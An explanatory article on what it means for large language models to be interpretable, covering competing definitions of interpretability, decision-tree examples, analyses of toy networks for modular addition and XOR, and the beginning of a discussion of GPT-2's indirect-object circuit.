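# Whether large language models are interpretable in any single sense

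## What it means to call a language model interpretable

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the extent to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Two recent papers can both be right about whether people understand LLMs, even though they seem to disagree, because they consider different things. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, consider everything a model does and describe a "black-box problem" in which models keep surprising people who know their design, training data and training objective. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) relies on a set of metrics for how a model uses concepts that people recognise,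 and reports that models trained in a particular way become easier to understand, by those metrics, as they become more capable.

### How a language model computes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything. For each token, the model then looks up a vector, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers are some of the model's weights, the permanent numbers set during training, of which a large model has billions. Training adjusted the weights repeatedly so that the model got better at predicting the next token in a vast body of text.

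The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. At each position, a head scores the relevance of the current token and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and combines information from the tokens in those proportions. Several heads run in parallel, each with its own weights. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" might at first contain both animal and sport features, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

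The feed-forward network consists of neurons and handles each position separately. In the standard design, a neuron multiplies every entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The resulting number sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the vector.

Heads and neurons never replace the vector. They add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer *l* as a plain sum:

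hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (what the attention heads add) + (what the feed-forward network adds)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that it is the only channel through which components affect one another across layers and positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more table of weights, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. The program picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and starts again.

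A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Someone who has a language model's files can print every weight and activation, and could in principle redo the arithmetic by hand. Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" for both: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps private. Many commercial language models are both. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) class common LLMs as uninterpretable because their users have no access to them. That fairly describes the users' position, but the reason would no longer apply if the company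 published the weights, even though the model would be no simpler.

The harder kind of opacity remains even after a model is published. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by concealment or by a lack of training in reading code, and considers only what skilled people with full access still cannot understand. Creel observes that someone who has the weights and the input can trace the response of every neuron in a smaller network and still not know how much each neuron contributed to the result.

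Full access to a model lets researchers run experiments on it. The most common is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Because every component adds its output to a running total, a researcher can remove one attention head's contribution, or replace it with its average over many texts or its value on another text, and run the model again. If the model then fails to close brackets, that head mattered to closing them, at least under that replacement. The experiment doesn't show what the head does, because removing parts with different functions can cause the same failure, just as a car stops without its fuel pump or without its spark plugs.

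### What researchers have meant by the word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. The main division is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

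Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton notes that such proofs exist for linear models but not for modern deep learning.

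Language models fail the first of these standards. A model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications for each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would take about 32 years to produce a single token. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective but thinks the limits of human cognition restrict it to a range of a few orders of magnitude, and 32 years is well outside that range. Whether language models are decomposable is less clear, because it depends on how someone divides the network into parts. An individual weight may have no clear meaning even when some larger unit has one. A part with an obvious meaning can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

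*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats the three levels as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems wrong on Lipton's wording, because a person can easily work through a network with four anonymous inputs and a dozen weights on paper, though none of its numbers need have any intuitive meaning. The nesting holds in the survey only because it defines simulatability more strictly, requiring that a person can reason about the model as a whole.

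Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures of what a network responds to, and lists of similar cases. Researchers can use them on models that nobody can simulate, but the explanations may lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the behaviour. Lipton gives the example of a game-playing system in which a second model explains the first one's moves in words. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its output may be plausible even if it has nothing to do with how the system chose the move.

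In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability broadly as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" and focus on how to test for it. They argue that people want explanations when a system's formal objective leaves something out, such as a notion of fairness too abstract to program or a list of possible failures too long to enumerate. People don't ask for explanations from a machine that sorts mail by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm and the problem is well studied.

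Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish evaluations by how close each comes to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in their actual work, as when doctors make diagnoses. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. They might be given an explanation and an input and asked to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or asked what would need to change for the output to be different. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal stand-in, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights. This presupposes that someone has already shown that the stand-in tracks human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim mainly recommend that the claim match the test, so a low complexity score, for example, should not be used as evidence that doctors catch more errors.

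The word "simulatability" has two meanings. For Lipton, a model either is or isn't simulatable, depending on whether a person can work through it by hand. In later experiments on forward simulation, the word refers to how well someone who has an explanation can predict what the model will do. A language model that fails Lipton's test completely can still score well on this measure for some narrow behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) applied the measure to five explanation methods, on text and tabular data, and found that only two clearly helped people predict the model's behaviour. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around a single input, helped only on tabular data. A method based on prototypes helped only when people had to predict the effect of changing an input. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them,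 so asking users whether they like an explanation can't replace testing whether they learned anything from it.

Creel's scheme comes from the philosophy of science and distinguishes three kinds of transparency in complex programs. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take inputs to outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Creel argues that each can exist without the others. Programmers who keep patching a climate model with local fixes may lose sight of the overall algorithm, even if they can read each line. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, which studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal. In a deep neural network, people know the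 learning algorithm but not how the learned algorithm arrives at its results. Creel counts that as a lack of functional transparency, and a complete printout of the activations doesn't provide that transparency.

Zhou and Danks (2020) start from people and their goals in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*. Engineers want to change a system's inner workings, so they need to know the causal process inside it. Users want to get something done with the system, so they need to know what it is for and under what conditions it works. "Affectees", the people affected by its decisions, can at most change the input, so they need to know which changes to it would have changed the output. For example, someone identified by a face recognition system wants to know whether the lighting mattered and has little use for a diagram of the network.

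Affectees can have what they need without knowing anything about the process that produces a system's outputs. Zhou and Danks give the example of the function x² − y². A person who knows that formula can predict every output of a system that computes it, without knowing whether the system squares both numbers and subtracts or multiplies x + y by x − y. The system is perfectly simulatable, but this doesn't address faithfulness to the process. Zhou and Danks infer that intelligibility is not a property of a model in isolation, and that it is several notions rather than one notion with adjustable settings. Philosophers dispute the second inference.

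The vocabulary varies among researchers. Gambhir and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject it models. Zhou and Danks use "intelligible" to cover the whole group of related concepts.

### Two decision trees

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) tests whether the definitions agree even on simple models, using two kinds that textbooks routinely call interpretable. Räz considers only the function from inputs to outputs that the trained model computes.

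A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

In a linear model, each weight gives the contribution of one input, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every other. A decision tree tests one input against a threshold, goes left or right, tests again, and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. Its behaviour in one region of the inputs is no guide to its behaviour in another. People understand a linear model through the form of its equation and a tree through the way it divides the possible inputs. Räz looks for a mathematical property of the functions that would explain why both count as highly interpretable, and finds none, because small trees are generally not linear, smooth or even continuous. Räz concludes that there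 are two paradigms of interpretability, even under this narrow reading of the word.

Size also complicates the question. Suppose a person needs ten seconds to read and apply one split in either of two decision trees, a full binary tree of depth 4, which has 16 leaves, and a balanced tree with 10,000 leaves.

| | Depth 4 | 10,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Splits in the whole tree | 15 | 9,999 |
| Splits behind one prediction | 4 | 13 or 14 |
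| Time to read the whole tree | 2.5 minutes | about 28 hours |
| Time to follow one prediction | 40 seconds | just over 2 minutes |

Following one prediction through the enormous decision tree takes slightly less time than reading the small tree from top to bottom. Lipton anticipated this and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The large tree is far too big to be simulatable in the first sense, but it easily qualifies in the second. The two trees can be equally transparent at the other levels, because each split may be a plain statement, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and the same training procedure can produce both trees.

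Creel would not count following one path through a decision tree as understanding the model. A person can follow the path to an error message in a program, for example, and know almost nothing about the rest of the program. Researchers who want the whole tree to be simulatable therefore limit its size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does this by capping the depth. There is no principled way to choose the cap, which Räz takes as a reason to treat interpretability as a matter of degree rather than all-or-nothing. We then don't have to define how small a tree must be to count as interpretable, only observe that interpretability falls as the tree grows.

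### The parts of an interpretability claim

A complete interpretability claim states who understands what, by what method, and to what degree. Without those details, "the large decision tree is interpretable" is neither true nor false. For example, a doctor can fully understand why the tree made a certain prediction for one patient by following the path to that prediction, but cannot understand the whole tree by reading it in an afternoon.

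An explanation may cover one output, one kind of behaviour, one component or the whole model. For the whole model, it is unclear whether any explanation short enough to read would be adequate. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly distinguish local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, from global interpretability, which means knowing the general patterns.

The audience need not be experts, or even people. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a "target entity", which is the audience in the four-part form and can be a specialist, a group, an idealised user or another AI system. In the paper's theory, this entity has a fixed vocabulary and a limited capacity for computation. A computer could use a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", but no human could, even if the rule were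 precise and contained only familiar words.

The method covers how the audience comes to understand the model, including the choice of decomposition and the information that goes into the explanation. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes classifying kinds of interpretability by what does the explaining as well as by what is explained. This distinction matters when, for example, a model rejects a loan application. The applicant asks only about the decision, but the best account of it may draw on the model's inner workings. The applicant may therefore have an interest in those workings, though people often assume otherwise.

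A language model's degree of interpretability may be a success rate in predicting its outputs, a measure of faithfulness or a formal score. These are different scales, so anyone making a claim about the degree should say which one they are using.

The two statements about language models seem to conflict less when put into this form. The black-box statement has the whole model as its target and scientists as its audience, covers all present methods, and puts the degree low. The claim that specially trained models get easier to understand has the model's use of certain concepts as its target. Its method is to build those concepts in during training, and its degree is a score for how independent the concepts are and how well they align with human meanings. Its audience is only implied, through the phrase "human-understandable concepts". On the metrics alone, this is a functionally-grounded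 result in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, and testing whether people understand the larger models better would take a different experiment.

### Three theses

The four-part form is only a notation, so someone who thinks interpretability is a single, fixed property of a model could use it too. They would expect three of the parts to make little difference, because the degree would always be all or nothing and changing the method or the audience would not change the verdict. The contrary view consists of three theses, and one can hold any of them without the others.

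The graded thesis is that understanding of a model comes in degrees, so "partly" can be a complete and accurate answer. The thesis would be in doubt if a partial explanation of a model gave its audience no ability to predict, repair or control anything until the last piece was in place. Degrees would then describe the progress of the research, not any understanding achieved so far. The thesis could also fail if one explanation covered more of a model's behaviour, another was more faithful on the part it covered, and nothing settled which gave more understanding. Coverage and faithfulness would each still come in degrees, but there would be no single scale for how interpretable a model is.

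According to the method-relative thesis, what an audience can understand about a target depends on the method. In its weak form, this is trivial, since good methods reveal more than bad ones without making the facts relative to the method. The stronger claim, which is worth testing, is that competent methods applied to the same target can produce incompatible explanations that all pass the same tests, a situation called non-identifiability. Evidence would count against this claim if researchers divided a model into different parts, ran different ablations and still arrived at the same account, or if their disagreements always turned out to come from an error in one of the methods.

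The audience-relative thesis is that the same model, or the same explanation of it, can be interpretable to some people and not to others. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach take this view in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* when they call intelligibility a human-centred concept with no one-size-fits-all solution. An older usage treats opacity as a property of the system itself. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the debate slides between this usage and one in which opacity describes the situation of the people trying to know the system. Evidence that experts understand more than beginners would not settle whether interpretability depends on the audience, since experts might simply have more of the same understanding. A reversal would be much stronger evidence: one explanation works better than another for engineers but worse for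 the people whom the decisions affect. If every audience ranked the explanations in the same order, or if an hour's instruction removed the differences between audiences, the case for treating interpretability as a property of the model alone would be very strong.

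## Two tiny networks whose every part can be inspected

Some neural networks are so small that researchers can inspect every component. In the smallest, they can test every possible circuit, meaning every subset of components and connections that might carry out a behaviour. Interpretability is most likely to succeed in such networks. The target is a whole model, the audience is the specialists who study it, and people already understand the task perfectly. If an explanation is still incomplete, or if competing explanations remain, the size of the model can't be the reason.

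### Adding numbers on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo P means adding them and keeping only the remainder after dividing by P. Clocks do this with P equal to 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with P equal to 113. Their main network has the same kinds of parts as a language model but only one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and soon got those right while doing badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm the networks learned.

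The algorithm treats each number as a position on a circle. If P were 7, each step would be a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 would sit at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Adding the angles gives 462.9°, which points in the same direction as 102.9°, two steps from zero. This is correct, since 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Adding angles gives the remainder because a full turn leads back to the start.

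The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it can't simply add angles. It combines the coordinates with two identities from school trigonometry, where w is the size of one step:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 5 and 4, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct, but the neighbours of the correct answer also score well. The network therefore repeats the calculation with steps of other sizes, called frequencies, and adds the scores. At frequency 2, each step is two-sevenths of a turn.

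| Candidate answer to 5 + 4 (modulo 7) | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The network with P equal to 113 used five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network. Cosines at the five frequencies reproduced 95% of the variation in its output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency captured more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When they replaced those neurons with the formulas, the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 3% and its accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything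 else cut the loss by 70%, so the other activity had been making the predictions slightly worse.

Knowing the frequencies also let them track changes inside the network during grokking. They measured how much of the network's performance came from the circle method at each point in training, and found that the method had built up gradually for thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed what remained of the memorised answers. This supports the graded thesis, because the explanation let its audience track grokking while an important part of the network was still unexplained.

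### What "fully" left out

Other researchers repeated the claim of completeness. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) described the result as a "completely understandable algorithm", and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still calls modular addition "fully reverse-engineered". The claim is defensible for the high-level algorithm of the networks in the original study, but not for how the neurons carry out that algorithm or what other networks do when they learn the same task.

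In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two other networks, one transformer with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, in which every head always gives both numbers equal weight. Ordinary attention can do the multiplication that the identities above require, but constant attention can't. They found a different algorithm in the network with constant attention, which they named the Pizza, and they called the earlier algorithm the Clock.

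The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle, halfway between them. Modulo 7, the pairs that add up to 2 are 1 and 1, 0 and 2, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5, and their midpoints all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the lines divide the circle into slices, and the slice that contains the midpoint gives the answer. The method works badly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls close to the centre, where all the slices meet. In the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

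Clock score: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is 0.90 for 4 and 5 but only 0.22 for 3 and 6. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

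Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to use the Clock, though wider networks switched to it only at higher proportions. Some networks appeared to combine both algorithms, and many fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which they left to analyse in detail later.

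The neurons were also unexplained. Earlier researchers knew what went into the feed-forward network and what came out, but had confirmed the step between them only by running it on every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, argue that this provides no understanding of the step, since the "explanation" is as long as the list of inputs. They found that the neurons in Pizza networks do numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one from each neuron.

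In these networks a neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, an operation called ReLU. Each neuron also has its own phase φ, an offset around the circle, and the weights that carry its output onwards have almost exactly twice that phase. Because the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all phases, from −π to π:

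∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the Clock score times a constant. The Pizza factor is the same for every neuron, so it multiplies the result afterwards.

Yip and colleagues also measured how much this explains. Across the four frequencies in their main network, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They then tried to prove a limit on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input, and the best limits they could prove were between 48% and 70%. Any limit under 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the computation. The gap between the measured errors and the proven limits reflects how the errors from unevenly placed rectangles cancel out, which they say they don't completely understand. The degree of explanation rarely has such a precise meaning in interpretability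 claims.

The explanation also fitted some networks better than others. Of 151 other networks trained in the same way from different random starting points, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The complete output of one network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, even though the network was thought to use the Pizza algorithm. R², the share of variation explained, was 0.98 for Clock and 0.86 for Pizza. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency. The signal helps most with the nearly opposite pairs that the Pizza algorithm handles badly. Zhong and colleagues had compared the formulas on one isolated circle at a time, which removes that signal, so both measurements can be right.

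Another paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), offered a "full mechanistic interpretation" of the same task. It studied a simpler network without attention and argued that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine into a solution. According to the paper, each neuron's output is a noisy signal for the answer, and the noise cancels out because the neurons' phases are evenly spread. This account is compatible with the one based on rectangles, since both rest on the doubled phase and the even spread.

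He and colleagues also explain how each neuron comes to have one frequency. Of the several frequencies in a neuron at the start of training, the strongest and best aligned comes to dominate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes sines and cosines are the right terms for describing the weights. On this view, no one had fully explained by October 2026 why training on sums produces sines and cosines.

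### One algorithm or two

*The Clock and the Pizza* seemed to show that similar networks can learn the same task in different ways. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus can't be split exactly this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and together the groups identify the correct one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

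McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that follow the same search procedure but store their data differently. They found that adding a layer, or letting the network learn how to represent its inputs, reduces the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a few, but they don't know why. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, a question they think researchers must answer before claiming full understanding.

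After comparing hundreds of trained networks, several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They also downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had used to illustrate the Clock and found that the inputs to its neurons formed a disc of midpoints, as in the Pizza.

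Their statistics support "nearly the same" better than "the same". The arrangement of phases differs only slightly between networks with ordinary and constant attention. But one of the original tests for telling the Clock from the Pizza still gives strongly different results for the two kinds of network. This test checks whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way. They also found that ordinary attention leads a few neurons to compute part of the Clock formula directly. Whether this amounts to one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm, as it would when comparing two pieces of software.

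In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that the Clock formula fits their network's output. Yip and colleagues later found that it also fits the output of a Pizza network, so a good fit can't show which of the two algorithms a network uses.

A change of method can also make an apparently obscure network clear. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use almost every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to the use of a decomposition suited to addition. Writing each number as a power of some fixed number turns multiplication into adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Described this way, the networks use few frequencies and their neurons fall into clear groups. This supports only the weak form of the method-relative thesis, because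 the earlier verdict was a mistake that a better method corrected.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

The modular addition studies compare accounts that researchers happened to think of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for rival accounts of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

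Different formulas give this result, including "A or B, and not both A and B" and "A and not B, or B and not A". These two have the same output for all four possible inputs but use different intermediate values. A mechanistic explanation must identify the intermediate values and where in the network they occur. Researchers search for such explanations with two main strategies.

One strategy is to find the circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else removed. They called a circuit perfect if it computed XOR without error, and found 85 perfect circuits. They tried to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate by choosing a threshold and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. The gates had to be consistent with one another from layer to layer. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8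 consistent interpretations each.

The number is so large partly because the same neuron can pass for different gates. In another XOR network that they trained, one neuron has two workable thresholds:

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Reading with threshold −0.003 | Reading with threshold 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | between the thresholds | 1 | 0 |
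| 1 and 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | "not both" | "neither" |

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm first and then locate it in the network. Suppose a researcher proposes the formula "A or B, and not both" and thinks a certain neuron holds the value of "A or B". The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0 and saves that neuron's activation, then runs it on 0 and 0 with the saved activation inserted. According to the formula, the output should change from 0 to 1. If every such swap has the predicted effect, the mapping between formula and network is perfect. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on the network with 85 circuits and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula.

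Together the strategies produced 45,702 explanations of the very small XOR network, most of them incompatible with one another. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The network is therefore a clear case of non-identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values could fit the data.

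The total overstates the disagreement in some ways. The neuron in the table has three levels of activation, which roughly track how many of its inputs are 1. "Not both" and "neither" are competing interpretations only because the method requires every neuron to have exactly two values. The 85 circuits don't depend on that requirement, but they need not conflict either, since each can compute XOR on its own. They conflict only if a researcher says that one of them is *the* circuit, and Méloux and colleagues quote several papers that use that wording. The tests also rule out many candidate explanations. In the network from the table, only 4 of 56 candidate formulas had a perfect mapping.

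In other ways the total is too low. The search for gates ignored any gate spread over several neurons, and the search for mappings covered only two formulas. More importantly, the counts grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

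### Completeness and uniqueness

An explanation is complete if it covers everything about the target that its audience wanted explained, and unique if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. It can have either property without the other. Each perfect XOR circuit, together with its gates, accounts for all of the network's outputs, but so do thousands of incompatible circuits. The 2023 account of modular addition was incomplete because it left out how the neurons work, but part of it is probably unique, since anyone who ablates that network's frequencies one at a time should find that the network depends on the same five.

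The two cases therefore support different theses. Modular addition shows that an explanation can improve by degrees, since later researchers added what the neurons do and the correction from the doubled frequency. XOR supports the strong form of the method-relative thesis, though so far only for toy networks. Nobody has listed all the rival explanations of a modular addition network, so it is unknown whether the whole account is unique.

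Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it doesn't if it helps people predict or control the network. This seems right for prediction, because every surviving explanation of the XOR network gives the same outputs. It is less convincing for control, because an engineer who deletes one circuit to remove a behaviour may find that another circuit still produces it. Explanatory pluralism, the view that one system can need several explanations, each suited to a different aim, doesn't remove this difficulty, because the competing explanations here all serve the same aim.

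In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected merely because it contains one more neuron than its rival. They see more promise in stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for leaving parts out. The formal framework for such tests is causal abstraction, which checks whether a simple algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. It adds that the standard definition is all-or-nothing and so hard to apply to partial explanations.

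Requiring a unique explanation may also be too strict. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

### From toy networks to language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the XOR counts don't carry over directly. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large models, but think that anyone who believes this must show why. One reason to expect fewer competing explanations in a language model is that it has to handle a huge variety of text, whereas XOR has only four possible inputs, so a test on its outputs rules out few explanations. Another is that networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations than those that learned one, although the decline stopped at about four gates.

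Larger networks can have even more valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

Some evidence now comes from real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so uniqueness may vary between outputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also starts from non-identifiability and examines the problems this causes when people rely on circuits as evidence for regulators.

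Completeness doesn't transfer easily to larger models either. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, while larger models have many. Even an explanation that is correct for a toy network may be wrong for a language model doing a similar task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, handles hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, a model using the toy networks' method would go around a circle of twelve and arrive directly at February. Llama instead adds 8 and 6 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses sines and cosines for the addition, so researchers who knew only the toy networks would have recognised the components but predicted the wrong algorithm.

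## One behaviour of GPT-2 analysed in thousands of ways

Researchers can check whether different analyses of one behaviour in a language model agree. The behaviour whose circuit they have studied most is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", who is the indirect object because she receives the drink.

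Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 sentences they generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

### Twenty-six attention heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's contribution at a time with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the right name then lost much of its lead over the wrong name, they counted the head as important. Next they searched for earlier heads that influenced those heads, and so on towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, a head "attends"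 to a token if it draws much of its information from that token's position.

| Group | What the heads do in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
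| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, use the signal to turn the name movers away from "John" |
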